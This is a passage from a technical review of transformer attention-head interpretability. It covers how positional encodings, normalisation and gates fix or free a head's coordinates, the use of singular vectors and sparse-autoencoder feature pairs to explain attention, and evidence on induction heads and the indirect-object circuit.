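Stretching a single axis also changes the attention score. Turning a key pair (k₁, k₂) by 90 degrees gives (−k₂, k₁), so the first pair contributes q₂k₁ − q₁k₂ at an offset of one. Doubling q₁ and halving k₁ changes this to q₂k₁/2 − 2q₁k₂. The score stays the same if we turn the query and key pairs by the same extra angle, because the order of two rotations in a plane doesn't matter. It also stays the same if we double the whole query pair and halve the whole key pair.

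*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* derives the general rule by requiring equal scores at every offset. If Λ acts on the queries, Λ′ acts on the keys and R(τ) is the rotation for offset τ, the condition is

Λᵀ R(τ) Λ′ = R(τ) for all τ

Setting τ = 0 makes Λ′ the inverse transpose of Λ, as in a plain head. The other offsets then require Λ′ to commute with every R(τ). If all the coordinate pairs rotate at different speeds, this leaves only one rotation and one rescaling per pair, the same group that Tran and colleagues give. A head of width 64 therefore has 64 free parameters in its choice of query and key coordinates, compared with 4,096 for a plain head.

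When the query and key are fixed and only the offset between them varies, each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates contributes a cosine wave with its own frequency to the attention score. A sum of waves with different frequencies separates into its components in only one way, so the model's behaviour determines how much each pair contributes. RoPE therefore singles out the plane of each pair but not the axes within it. Ablating a whole pair has a well-defined meaning, but the effect of ablating half a pair depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The amount by which a head's QK circuit varies with the offset is also independent of the coordinates, which is why *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* can use it to predict the head's role.

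Some planes are more distinct than others. If two pairs turned at the same speed, we could mix them without changing the attention scores, and any coordinates that a design leaves unrotated can still be mixed freely with one another. In a head of width 64 with the usual speeds, the two slowest pairs turn by only about 0.8 and 1.0 degrees over 100 tokens. Mixing these two pairs would hardly change any score on a short text, even though their planes are strictly distinct.

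Lengths and angles of whole keys remain arbitrary, because we can rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. If we double the first pair of every key and halve the first pair of every query, the keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it can discard different keys in two models that compute the same function, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out.

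In a plain head, the zero point of the keys is arbitrary because adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally. RoPE fixes the zero point because it rotates the added vector by a different angle at each position, so the scores no longer shift equally.

Kim notes that the values and the output matrix keep their symmetry whatever the positional encoding. Some positional encodings also preserve the symmetry of queries and keys. Older transformers add a vector of sines and cosines to the input of the attention layer, and Tran and colleagues show that this does not change the symmetry.

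### Normalizing queries and keys

Queries and keys can grow during training until the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position. Query-key normalization prevents this by dividing each query and key by its root-mean-square size before the dot product. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by a scale. The scale is a single learned number in both *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) and *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models.

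Suppose we apply an invertible map A to the queries and B to the keys, and require every normalised score to stay the same. A perpendicular query and key have a score of zero, so they must stay perpendicular, which forces B to be a multiple of the inverse transpose of A. The normalised score also divides by both lengths, so A must change the length of every query by the same factor. A must therefore be a rotation or reflection, possibly with an overall scale.

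The mixing map from the plain head fails this test. It adds the second query coordinate to the first and subtracts the first key coordinate from the second, which turns the query (0, 2) and the key (0, 1) into (2, 2) and (0, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine drops from 1 to 0.71. Overall scale, however, is less constrained than before, because we can multiply W_Q by 10 without changing W_K.

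Many implementations replace the single scale with a learned gain for every coordinate. If q̄ and k̄ are the normalised query and key, and γ and δ are the two lists of gains, the score without RoPE is

Σ_c γ_c δ_c q̄_c k̄_c

up to a constant. Take two coordinates whose products γ_c δ_c are 4 and 1. If q̄ and k̄ both point along the first axis with length 1, the score is 4, and after we rotate both by 90 degrees it is 1. Swapping the two gains repairs this. After a 45-degree rotation no choice of gains works, because the exact correction would need a term that multiplies one query coordinate by the other key coordinate, and separate gains can't supply it. If all the products differ in size, we can only reorder the coordinates along with their gains and flip their signs. The individual gains are still arbitrary, since we can double γ_c and halve δ_c.

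Gains elsewhere in a transformer don't have this effect. Li and Shen show that we can fold the gains of the normalisation before a layer into the layer's weights. We can't do this with the query and key gains, because a normalisation separates them from W_Q and W_K and no weight matrix follows them.

How distinct the axes become depends on training. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trains small models with one list of query gains and one list of key gains per layer, and every gain starts at 2.0. At first, then, any rotation of the coordinates leaves the scores unchanged. If two coordinates end up with query-key gain products of 4.0 and 4.1, mixing them still changes the scores very little.

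According to *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), implementations commonly share the gains among all heads in a layer. If we reorder the coordinates of one head, we then have to reorder those of every other head in the same way, so coordinate 17 of one head corresponds to coordinate 17 of the next. This shared numbering gives no reason to expect two heads to use coordinate 17 for the same thing.

A model can combine normalization with RoPE. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of attention collapse in low-precision training, normalizes without gains before the rotation. Apart from overall scales, the only freedom left in choosing coordinates is one angle for each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates together. If a model also has gains, and they differ within a pair, they stretch the pair's two axes by different amounts. This fixes the axes up to quarter turns and sign changes.

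### Gates on a head's output

A design can also single out coordinates outside the queries and keys. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of gated attention in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. A gate here is usually a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream and uses to scale something else. Gates worked best when applied to the averaged value vector, just before W_O.

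The elementwise variant singles out value coordinates because it has a separate gate for each one. Suppose the averaged value is (3, 1) and the gates are (1, 0), so the output is (3, 0). If we add the second coordinate to the first before gating, the vector becomes (4, 1) and the gates turn it into (4, 0). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first then leaves (4, 0) rather than (3, 0), so the mixing no longer cancels. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the same fact about coordinate-by-coordinate products to explain why rotations don't pass through a gated MLP.

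If the gates vary independently from token to token, the only changes of basis that preserve the head's output are reordering the value coordinates and rescaling each one. Each coordinate then works much like a gated neuron, with the averaged value in place of the neuron's second weighted sum, and deleting a coordinate removes a specific part of what the head does.

The headwise variant multiplies every coordinate of a head by the same gate value, so any mixing of value coordinates still cancels. But it does strengthen the boundary between heads. Two heads without gates that have identical attention patterns can exchange parts of their OV circuits without changing the output. If their gates differ, the exchange changes the output.

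In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, elementwise gates reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, and headwise gates reduced it to 5.792. Headwise gates therefore gave almost 90% of the improvement while adding 1.6 million parameters instead of 201 million. Elementwise gates on the values before averaging, which also single out value coordinates, reached 5.820. Gates on queries or keys helped much less. Gates after W_O also helped little, and they act on residual stream coordinates, so they add no preferred coordinates inside the head.

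These figures measure how well the models predict text. A gate encourages features to align with value coordinates, as an activation function encourages them to align with neurons, but neurons are often polysemantic anyway.

Each row of the table adds one choice to an otherwise plain head and lists the changes that remain possible.

| Design choice | Queries and keys | Values and output matrix |
|---|---|---|
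| None | any invertible map | any invertible map |
| RoPE with distinct speeds | a rotation and a rescaling of each pair | any invertible map |
| Query-key normalization with one scale | a rotation or reflection, overall scales | any invertible map |
| Query-key normalization with distinct gain products | reordering, sign changes, overall scales | any invertible map |
| One output gate per head | any invertible map | any invertible map |
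| One output gate per coordinate | any invertible map | reordering, rescaling of each coordinate |

### What the optimizer adds

Training can also favour coordinates that the design leaves free. The clearest evidence comes from the residual stream, where Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a smaller model in 2023 and came to suspect that the Adam optimizer causes it. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

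They then trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. In the first model, all layers shared one rotation. The stream had a kurtosis near 3, but the rotated vectors that entered the layers had tails as heavy as the original model's. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and only small tails remained. Both models performed about as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need the extreme values. The second model's result also suggests that extreme values build up because many layers work in the same coordinates.

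Caples and Neuhaus later tested the suspicion about Adam in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is only one small model, but the difference in kurtosis is very large and in the direction the theory predicts.

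Both studies measured the residual stream, so Adam's effect inside a head is less certain. Adam could favour the stored axes there too, but the effect was weak when layers did not share coordinates, and the coordinates inside a head belong to a single layer. I therefore expect a smaller preference inside heads, though this is a conjecture.

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) applies Noether's theorem, which in physics links symmetries to conserved quantities, to training methods that respect a head's rotational symmetry. Under these methods, each independent rotation inside a head has a conserved quantity similar to angular momentum. A plain head of width 64 has 2,016 of these quantities for its queries and keys and another 2,016 for its values and outputs. An optimizer that depends on the axes breaks the symmetry that produces them.

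### Very large query and key values

In models with RoPE, a few query and key coordinates can be far larger than the rest. This causes problems for methods that store numbers at low precision, because a few extreme numbers use up most of the available range. Rotating the coordinates can spread out these extremes, but *GaugeQuant* does this only for values and outputs. For queries and keys, the rotations that commute with RoPE have only one angle per pair of coordinates, which it judges too few to help much.

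As in a plain head, we can't tell from a coordinate's size alone whether it is important, because we can lengthen a query pair and shorten the matching key pair to compensate. This rescaling doesn't change the product of the two lengths.

Even a large product may have little effect on attention. If every key has the same large vector in a slowly turning pair, that pair adds nearly the same amount to the score of every nearby position, and the softmax cancels most of it. A better measure is how much the pair's contribution varies across the positions the head can attend to.

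RoPE alone does not determine which coordinate in a pair holds the large value, since a 45-degree rotation changes (50, 0) into about (35, 35). If large values kept appearing along one stored axis rather than across its plane, RoPE could not explain it, and the likely causes would be unequal gains or the optimizer. A researcher would have to vary the text and see which tokens change the pair's contribution to the score to find out whether the pair means anything.

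## Looking for meaningful directions inside a head

A head's internal coordinates are arbitrary, but its QK and OV circuits, which act on the residual stream, are not. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream and use the circuits to work out how the head treats them. One approach derives the directions from the head's weights by singular value decomposition. The other learns them from the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, then computes how much each pair of directions contributes to an attention score.

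### Singular vectors of a circuit

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. For the QK circuit of a head of width d_h, it gives

W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where k runs from 1 to d_h. The u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream, and so are the v_k. The singular values σ_k are nonnegative numbers in descending order. The attention score then becomes

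score_ij = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) / √d_h

A term adds a lot to the score when the residual stream has large components of the same sign along u_k at the query position and along v_k at the key position. A head of width 64 has 64 terms, which sum exactly to the score.

For the OV circuit, each u_k is a direction the head reads, and the corresponding v_k is the direction it writes in response. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses these pairs to describe heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

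Changing the head's internal coordinates affects neither circuit, so it doesn't affect their singular vectors. Of the many ways to split a circuit into rank-one pieces, the SVD picks one by requiring the pieces to be perpendicular on both sides. The head's computation imposes no such requirement, so singular vectors are meaningful only if the features happen to meet it. (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead learns rank-one pieces of W_Q and W_K by training.)

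### What the decomposition assumes

Suppose a head attends when the query has feature a and the key has feature c, or when the query has b and the key has d. All four directions have length 1 and both pairs are equally strong, so the QK circuit is acᵀ + bdᵀ. On the key side c and d are perpendicular, but on the query side a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The same circuit equals

½(a + b)(c + d)ᵀ + ½(a − b)(c − d)ᵀ

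and these are the two pieces that the SVD returns, because a + b is perpendicular to a − b. No singular vector matches a feature, even on the key side, where the features are perpendicular. If the first pair were much stronger than the second, the top singular vectors would lie close to a and c.

Even when features are perpendicular, the singular vectors may not match them if their singular values are equal. If a and b were also perpendicular, acᵀ + bdᵀ and the rewritten version would both be valid decompositions, and which one the software returns would be arbitrary. When two singular values are merely close, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. The plane they span is much more stable, so it is safer to interpret than either vector alone.

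*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares heads only by the whole subspaces they read from and write to. An older measure of how strongly one head feeds another gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. The weighting therefore matters most for the highest-scoring pairs, which a researcher would want to examine first.

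The SVD also depends on which directions in the residual stream count as perpendicular, and this can change when we fold the normalisation gains into a layer's weights. Suppose two singular vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the gains are 2 and 0.5. Folding in the gains turns these directions into (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which are only 28 degrees apart. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, so the SVD of the new circuit must return different ones. Two researchers could therefore get different singular vectors from the same model if only one of them folded in the gains.

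RoPE complicates this further because its rotation gives the head a different QK circuit at each offset between query and key, so an SVD at one offset describes only that offset. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the weight matrices have full rank, we can apply the rotation to the token vectors instead and use one QK matrix per head. This gives the correct scores, but each singular vector of that matrix corresponds to a different direction in the original stream at each position.

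### How many directions a head uses at once

Much of the evidence for singular vectors comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, ran GPT-2 small on 256 such prompts and split each head's attention scores into their 64 terms. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three.

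The number of terms each head used was consistent with its known function. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one term, while a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token used many, as we'd expect if it has to compare whole tokens. Head 6 in layer 8 used about the same six terms across prompts.

A small count is weak evidence by itself, because the discarding rule produces small sets whenever large terms cancel. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, −2, −4 and −5, the rule keeps only the 5, whatever basis they come from. Franco and Crovella's interventions are more convincing. They traced each signal back to the earlier heads that had written it, and removed the signal from single connections. This usually lowered the model's preference for the right name, and doubling the signal raised it. The interventions barely changed the residual stream, which generally had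 a cosine similarity above 0.999 before and after. A trace limited to the most frequent connections recovered 69% of the heads in a circuit that earlier researchers had found by other means, and about half of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether a few singular directions could reproduce the whole model's behaviour. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and trained a mask that scales each direction up or down, with a penalty for keeping many. In attention outputs and MLPs, they replaced activations along the suppressed directions with those from an altered prompt instead of zeroing them.

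| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from full model | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Greater-than (predicting a larger number) | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| Gender pronoun ("he" or "she") | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

The KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities moved, and is zero if they did not change. The pronoun result is good, but an exact match of 0.33 on greater-than suggests that the mask lost much of that behaviour. The selected directions did better than those with the largest singular values. The mask could only scale fixed singular directions, so we can't tell whether another basis would have needed fewer directions.

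In head 6 of layer 9, one direction separated names (average value 3.52) from actions (average value −4.44). Another responded to names, more strongly at their first mention. The head's top singular direction responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text. Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* traced a related effect in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B to "control signals", which make heads attend to a token, often the first, that has no special relevance to the text. A direction can therefore strongly affect a head's attention without representing anything about the content.

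### When singular vectors line up with features

All of these studies assume that singular vectors correspond to features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested this assumption in a small model with directly observable features. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while a head learned to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another in the key. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along those two features. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

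Their explanation is that training pulls the head's top singular vectors towards the most important pair of features, while the penalty for interference pushes the features apart. They prove the first effect for fixed features with little interference, and the second for a fixed head. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 20 pairs mattered to the head and all 40 features in them matched a singular vector. However, the target strengths of these pairs declined steadily from 26 to 7, which favours well-separated singular values, whereas a real head may have several features of about equal importance.

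The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. The researchers measured that preference as the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, the heads involved in IOI depended on fewer terms as training went on, typically one to four by the end. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

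This control resolves the concern about the discarding rule, because a small count that came only from cancellation should survive the rotation. It shows that singular vectors are better than random directions, but not that each one is a feature. Some may instead point where many features cluster. The largest contributions often came from directions with the smallest singular values, so examining only the top few singular vectors, as is usual, could miss the directions that matter.

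Franco, Rohr and colleagues offer the broadest test of whether people can interpret the directions. Their method, ACC++, starts with every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction, and removes the most influential ones until the head stops attending to the chosen token. Most of the signals it found used a single direction. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, its circuits averaged 87 components, compared with 688 for the previous method. A language model then described each signal, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing requires only that a description do better than chance, so the result for Gemma, the largest of the three models, is not encouraging.

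### Pairs of learned features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from features instead of weights. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which lets them write the stream at any position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Let f_m be the direction of feature m, a_m its strength at the query position and c_m its strength at the key position. Multiplying out the attention score gives

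score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n · (f_m W_Q W_Kᵀ f_nᵀ) / √d_h + terms with a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and separates the part that depends only on the weights from the feature strengths, which depend on the text. Like the singular vectors, the terms stay the same when we change the head's internal coordinates.

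Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". The attention from the final "Mary" to "Sue" came from two separate matches between features at those positions. Features for "Mary" matched features for a token that follows "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle, present at both positions, matched each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little.

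Suppose, for example, that the two matches contribute 4 and 3 and the mixed pairs contribute nothing. A single query direction paired with a single key direction can't produce that pattern, because if it gave both matches a positive score, it would also give the mixed pairs nonzero scores. The head must therefore use at least two pairs of directions. Other contributions included one between the query-side bias and general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

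The researchers tested the account on a simpler prompt about "Aunt Sally". They selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and reduced the features for an aunt's name on the key side, only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the features drive the attention, though it doesn't show what any single head contributes.

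The terms always add up to the score, even with a bad autoencoder, because the error terms absorb whatever the features miss. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct the stream as a whole, so one with a small overall error could still miss a faint direction that a particular head is very sensitive to. Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to explain how Haiku recognises the right answer to a multiple-choice question, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

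The list of terms can also be long. If 100 features are active at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs. Since the softmax compares scores across positions, a large term explains attention to a token only if other tokens don't get a similar contribution. The researchers still had to check for this by hand.

The two approaches can check each other. Some heads in Haiku attend more strongly when a statement is correct, such as "bananas are yellow", and others attend more strongly when it is wrong. Feature pairs contributed mostly positive amounts in the first group and negative amounts in the second. The eigenvalues of the QK circuits, which don't depend on the autoencoder, also tended to be positive in the first group and negative in the second.

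### More features than dimensions

Singular vectors give at most d_h pairs of directions, while an autoencoder can learn many thousands of features. A head of width two that matches three features shows what happens when the features outnumber the dimensions. Let the features be perpendicular in the residual stream, and let the head map them to three directions 120 degrees apart, in the same way for queries and keys. Leaving out the division by √d_h, the scores for the nine feature pairs are

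| | Key feature 1 | Key feature 2 | Key feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query feature 1** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Query feature 2** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Query feature 3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The head works well, since each feature attends most strongly to its own match. But its two nonzero singular values are both 1.5, so the SVD can return any two perpendicular directions in a certain plane. One such direction mixes the features in proportions of 2, −1 and −1, and no direction in the plane has a cosine similarity above 0.82 with any single feature.

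Feature pairs would reveal the whole table if the autoencoder had learned all three features. If it had missed the third, that feature's match would end up among the error terms. The negative entries could be interference from representing three features in two dimensions, even though they look like inhibition between features.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found that trained heads do share dimensions in this way. They trained single heads of width 8 or 16 to find the item whose two hidden variables matched those of a query. To isolate one variable, they averaged the products of query and key coordinates over matching pairs, did the same over pairs that differed only in that variable, and subtracted. The rank of the result equalled the variable's number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions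 for both variables. When it had too few, the method no longer recovered the right ranks, because the head had compressed the variables into shared dimensions. With binary variables the heads still reached 99% accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that a head has enough dimensions to keep its variables separate.

The method needs no autoencoder, but the researcher has to choose the feature in advance. It also works in the head's own coordinates and counts the singular values that make up 99% of the total squared size. An invertible map inside the head can change that count.

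When a head represents more features than it has dimensions, the most important features may be less affected. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella created this condition in a small model and found that most singular vectors still matched a feature. They also found some evidence that the least important features shared a pair of singular vectors. Lee and colleagues found interpretable low-rank subspaces in heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B too, but they leave open how often heads in such models represent more features than they have dimensions.

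## Heads with a recognisable job

Many attention heads seem to acquire a recognisable job during training. Researchers have found heads that attend to the previous token, heads that continue a repeated sequence and heads that copy a name into the answer. The evidence for specialised heads comes from examples like these and from experiments that remove heads or alter their outputs.

### Removing most of the heads

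In 2019, Voita and colleagues tested how many heads a model needs. They took a trained English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads and trained it further with a penalty for every head it kept. Removing 38 heads lowered its BLEU score, which rates translations from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. The last heads removed tended to be those with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation.

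Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads of a translation model, and about 40% of the 144 heads of the language model BERT, without retraining before performance dropped noticeably. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) concludes from the two studies that heads are both specialised and highly redundant.

These numbers are better evidence of how many heads a task needs than of how many were doing something. The translation model kept training while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could have taken over some of the work. An average score also hides narrow jobs, because removing a head that matters for one sentence in a thousand can leave the score almost unchanged. To find out what a head does, researchers have to look at the inputs on which it matters.

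### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied example of a head with a job. They continue patterns of the form A B ... A by predicting B. Suppose a text contains "blue kettle" and later the word "blue" again. Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "kettle":

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "kettle" to "blue". It writes into the residual stream at "kettle" the information that the token before it was "blue".
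2. At the second "blue", the induction head looks for positions whose previous token was "blue". It finds "kettle", attends to it, and raises the score of "kettle" as the next token.

The induction head can't do this without the first head, because its key at "kettle" has to contain information about the preceding token, which only an earlier attention layer can put there. Models with a single layer therefore don't form induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

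Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's score. Random tokens are useful because the model can't predict them from anything it learned about language.

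"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 transformers followed through training and more than 50,000 head ablations. The researchers measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. Most of that benefit appeared suddenly, early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the benefit changed to match. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit.

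Olsson and colleagues call this evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models. They call it medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most of the benefit large models get from context, since something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind, and used this to predict a head's output from the tokens in the context, ignoring their order. They then replaced the real outputs with these predictions for the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of the text. They did this in three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training.

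For roughly the first 100 training steps, the substitution barely changed the loss, even though training lowered the loss by more than three nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability) over that period. The gap between the loss with and without the substitution began to grow around step 128 and rose sharply from steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. It rose at the same stage in all three models despite their very different sizes.

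Adler and colleagues also scored each of the 144 heads in the smallest model by how far its output departed from the prediction and by how strongly it behaved like an induction head. The two scores were not significantly correlated up to step 256. The correlation then reached 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 as the induction heads formed, then declined somewhat as other heads learned to use context in other ways.

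### The circuit for completing a sentence with a name

The most detailed account of heads working together concerns indirect object identification. In the sentence about the drink, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, and the correct completion is "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
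|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | record at each token what came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | use that record to detect that "John" is repeated |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
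| Backup name movers | 8 | copy "Mary" mainly when the name movers are missing |

The algorithm finds the name that occurs twice, avoids it, and copies the other one. The labels also match later findings. Ahmad and colleagues found that head 6 in layer 9, one of the three name movers, has a direction that separates names from actions.

The backup heads can make ablation understate how much the name movers contribute. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the model still gave the right name the higher score, because the backups increased their contributions. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the score of "Mary" relative to "John" and the backups add 0.2. If the backups' contribution rises to 2.5 after the name movers are removed, the total falls only from 3.2 to 2.5. The name movers' contribution, measured by ablation, would then be 0.7, less than a quarter of the 3.0 they add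 in the intact model.

Adler and colleagues' method doesn't involve the name task, so it partly checks the labels. They ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their average outputs on ordinary text departed from the prediction. The top 20 included three of the circuit's four induction heads and five of its eleven name movers, counting backups. A random 20 would include about two of those 15 heads. The ranking shows that many of these heads also depend strongly on context in ordinary text, but not that they do the jobs in the table.

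The same survey found five heads in the first layers that mainly move information about absolute position, a job that the name task would not have revealed. Between 90% and 99% of the variation in their outputs for a given token lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses to encode position. One head usually attends to the previous token, another attends widely, and three attend to the marker at the start of the text.

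### Predicting a head's job from its weights

All these methods run the model on text. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* tries to do without it in models with RoPE. Let M(Δ) be a head's QK circuit when the query and key are Δ positions apart. The paper defines a number ρ for each head:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖M(Δ) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. A head with ρ = 0 has attention scores that don't depend on distance at any of these offsets. If a head used a single RoPE pair and used both its axes equally, the ratio at one offset would be 2 − 2cos φ, where φ is the angle the pair has turned. That is 1 for an angle of 60 degrees and about 0.0003 for an angle of one degree, so heads that rely on slowly turning pairs have a low ρ.

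An induction head has to find a matching token however far back it is, so its ρ should be low. The paper measured induction behaviour on repeated random tokens and compared it with ρ in four models.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
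| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlation is clear in every model, but it is too weak to identify induction heads reliably. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 300 of them. A low ρ means that distance has little effect on a head's scores, which would also be true of a head that matches some other kind of content. The title refers to specialisation in general, but the paper tests only induction heads.

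The paper also uses ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method for stretching RoPE to longer texts. Applying YaRN to every head raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. The paper doesn't compare this with a random half, so part of the improvement may come from changing fewer heads.

### Whether the same heads recur across inputs

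If a head has a job in some task, it should matter on most examples of that task and matter less on other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both expectations in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

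For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every head and feed-forward block by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. The main scoring method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how the answer would change if a component's activation were replaced with its activation from an altered prompt.

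The circuits were very consistent across prompts for the same task. For the median combination of model and task, 88.6% of a prompt's own circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second scoring method, RelP, consistency was 78.4% and the gap was 5.4 points.

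Feed-forward blocks explain much of this consistency. Each block contains thousands of neurons but is ranked as one component alongside single heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks, so a circuit of 10% contains about 24 components, nearly all of them blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, blocks make up 4% of the components but 14 of the 17 that all six tasks share. High consistency at this level is therefore weak evidence that individual heads have stable jobs.

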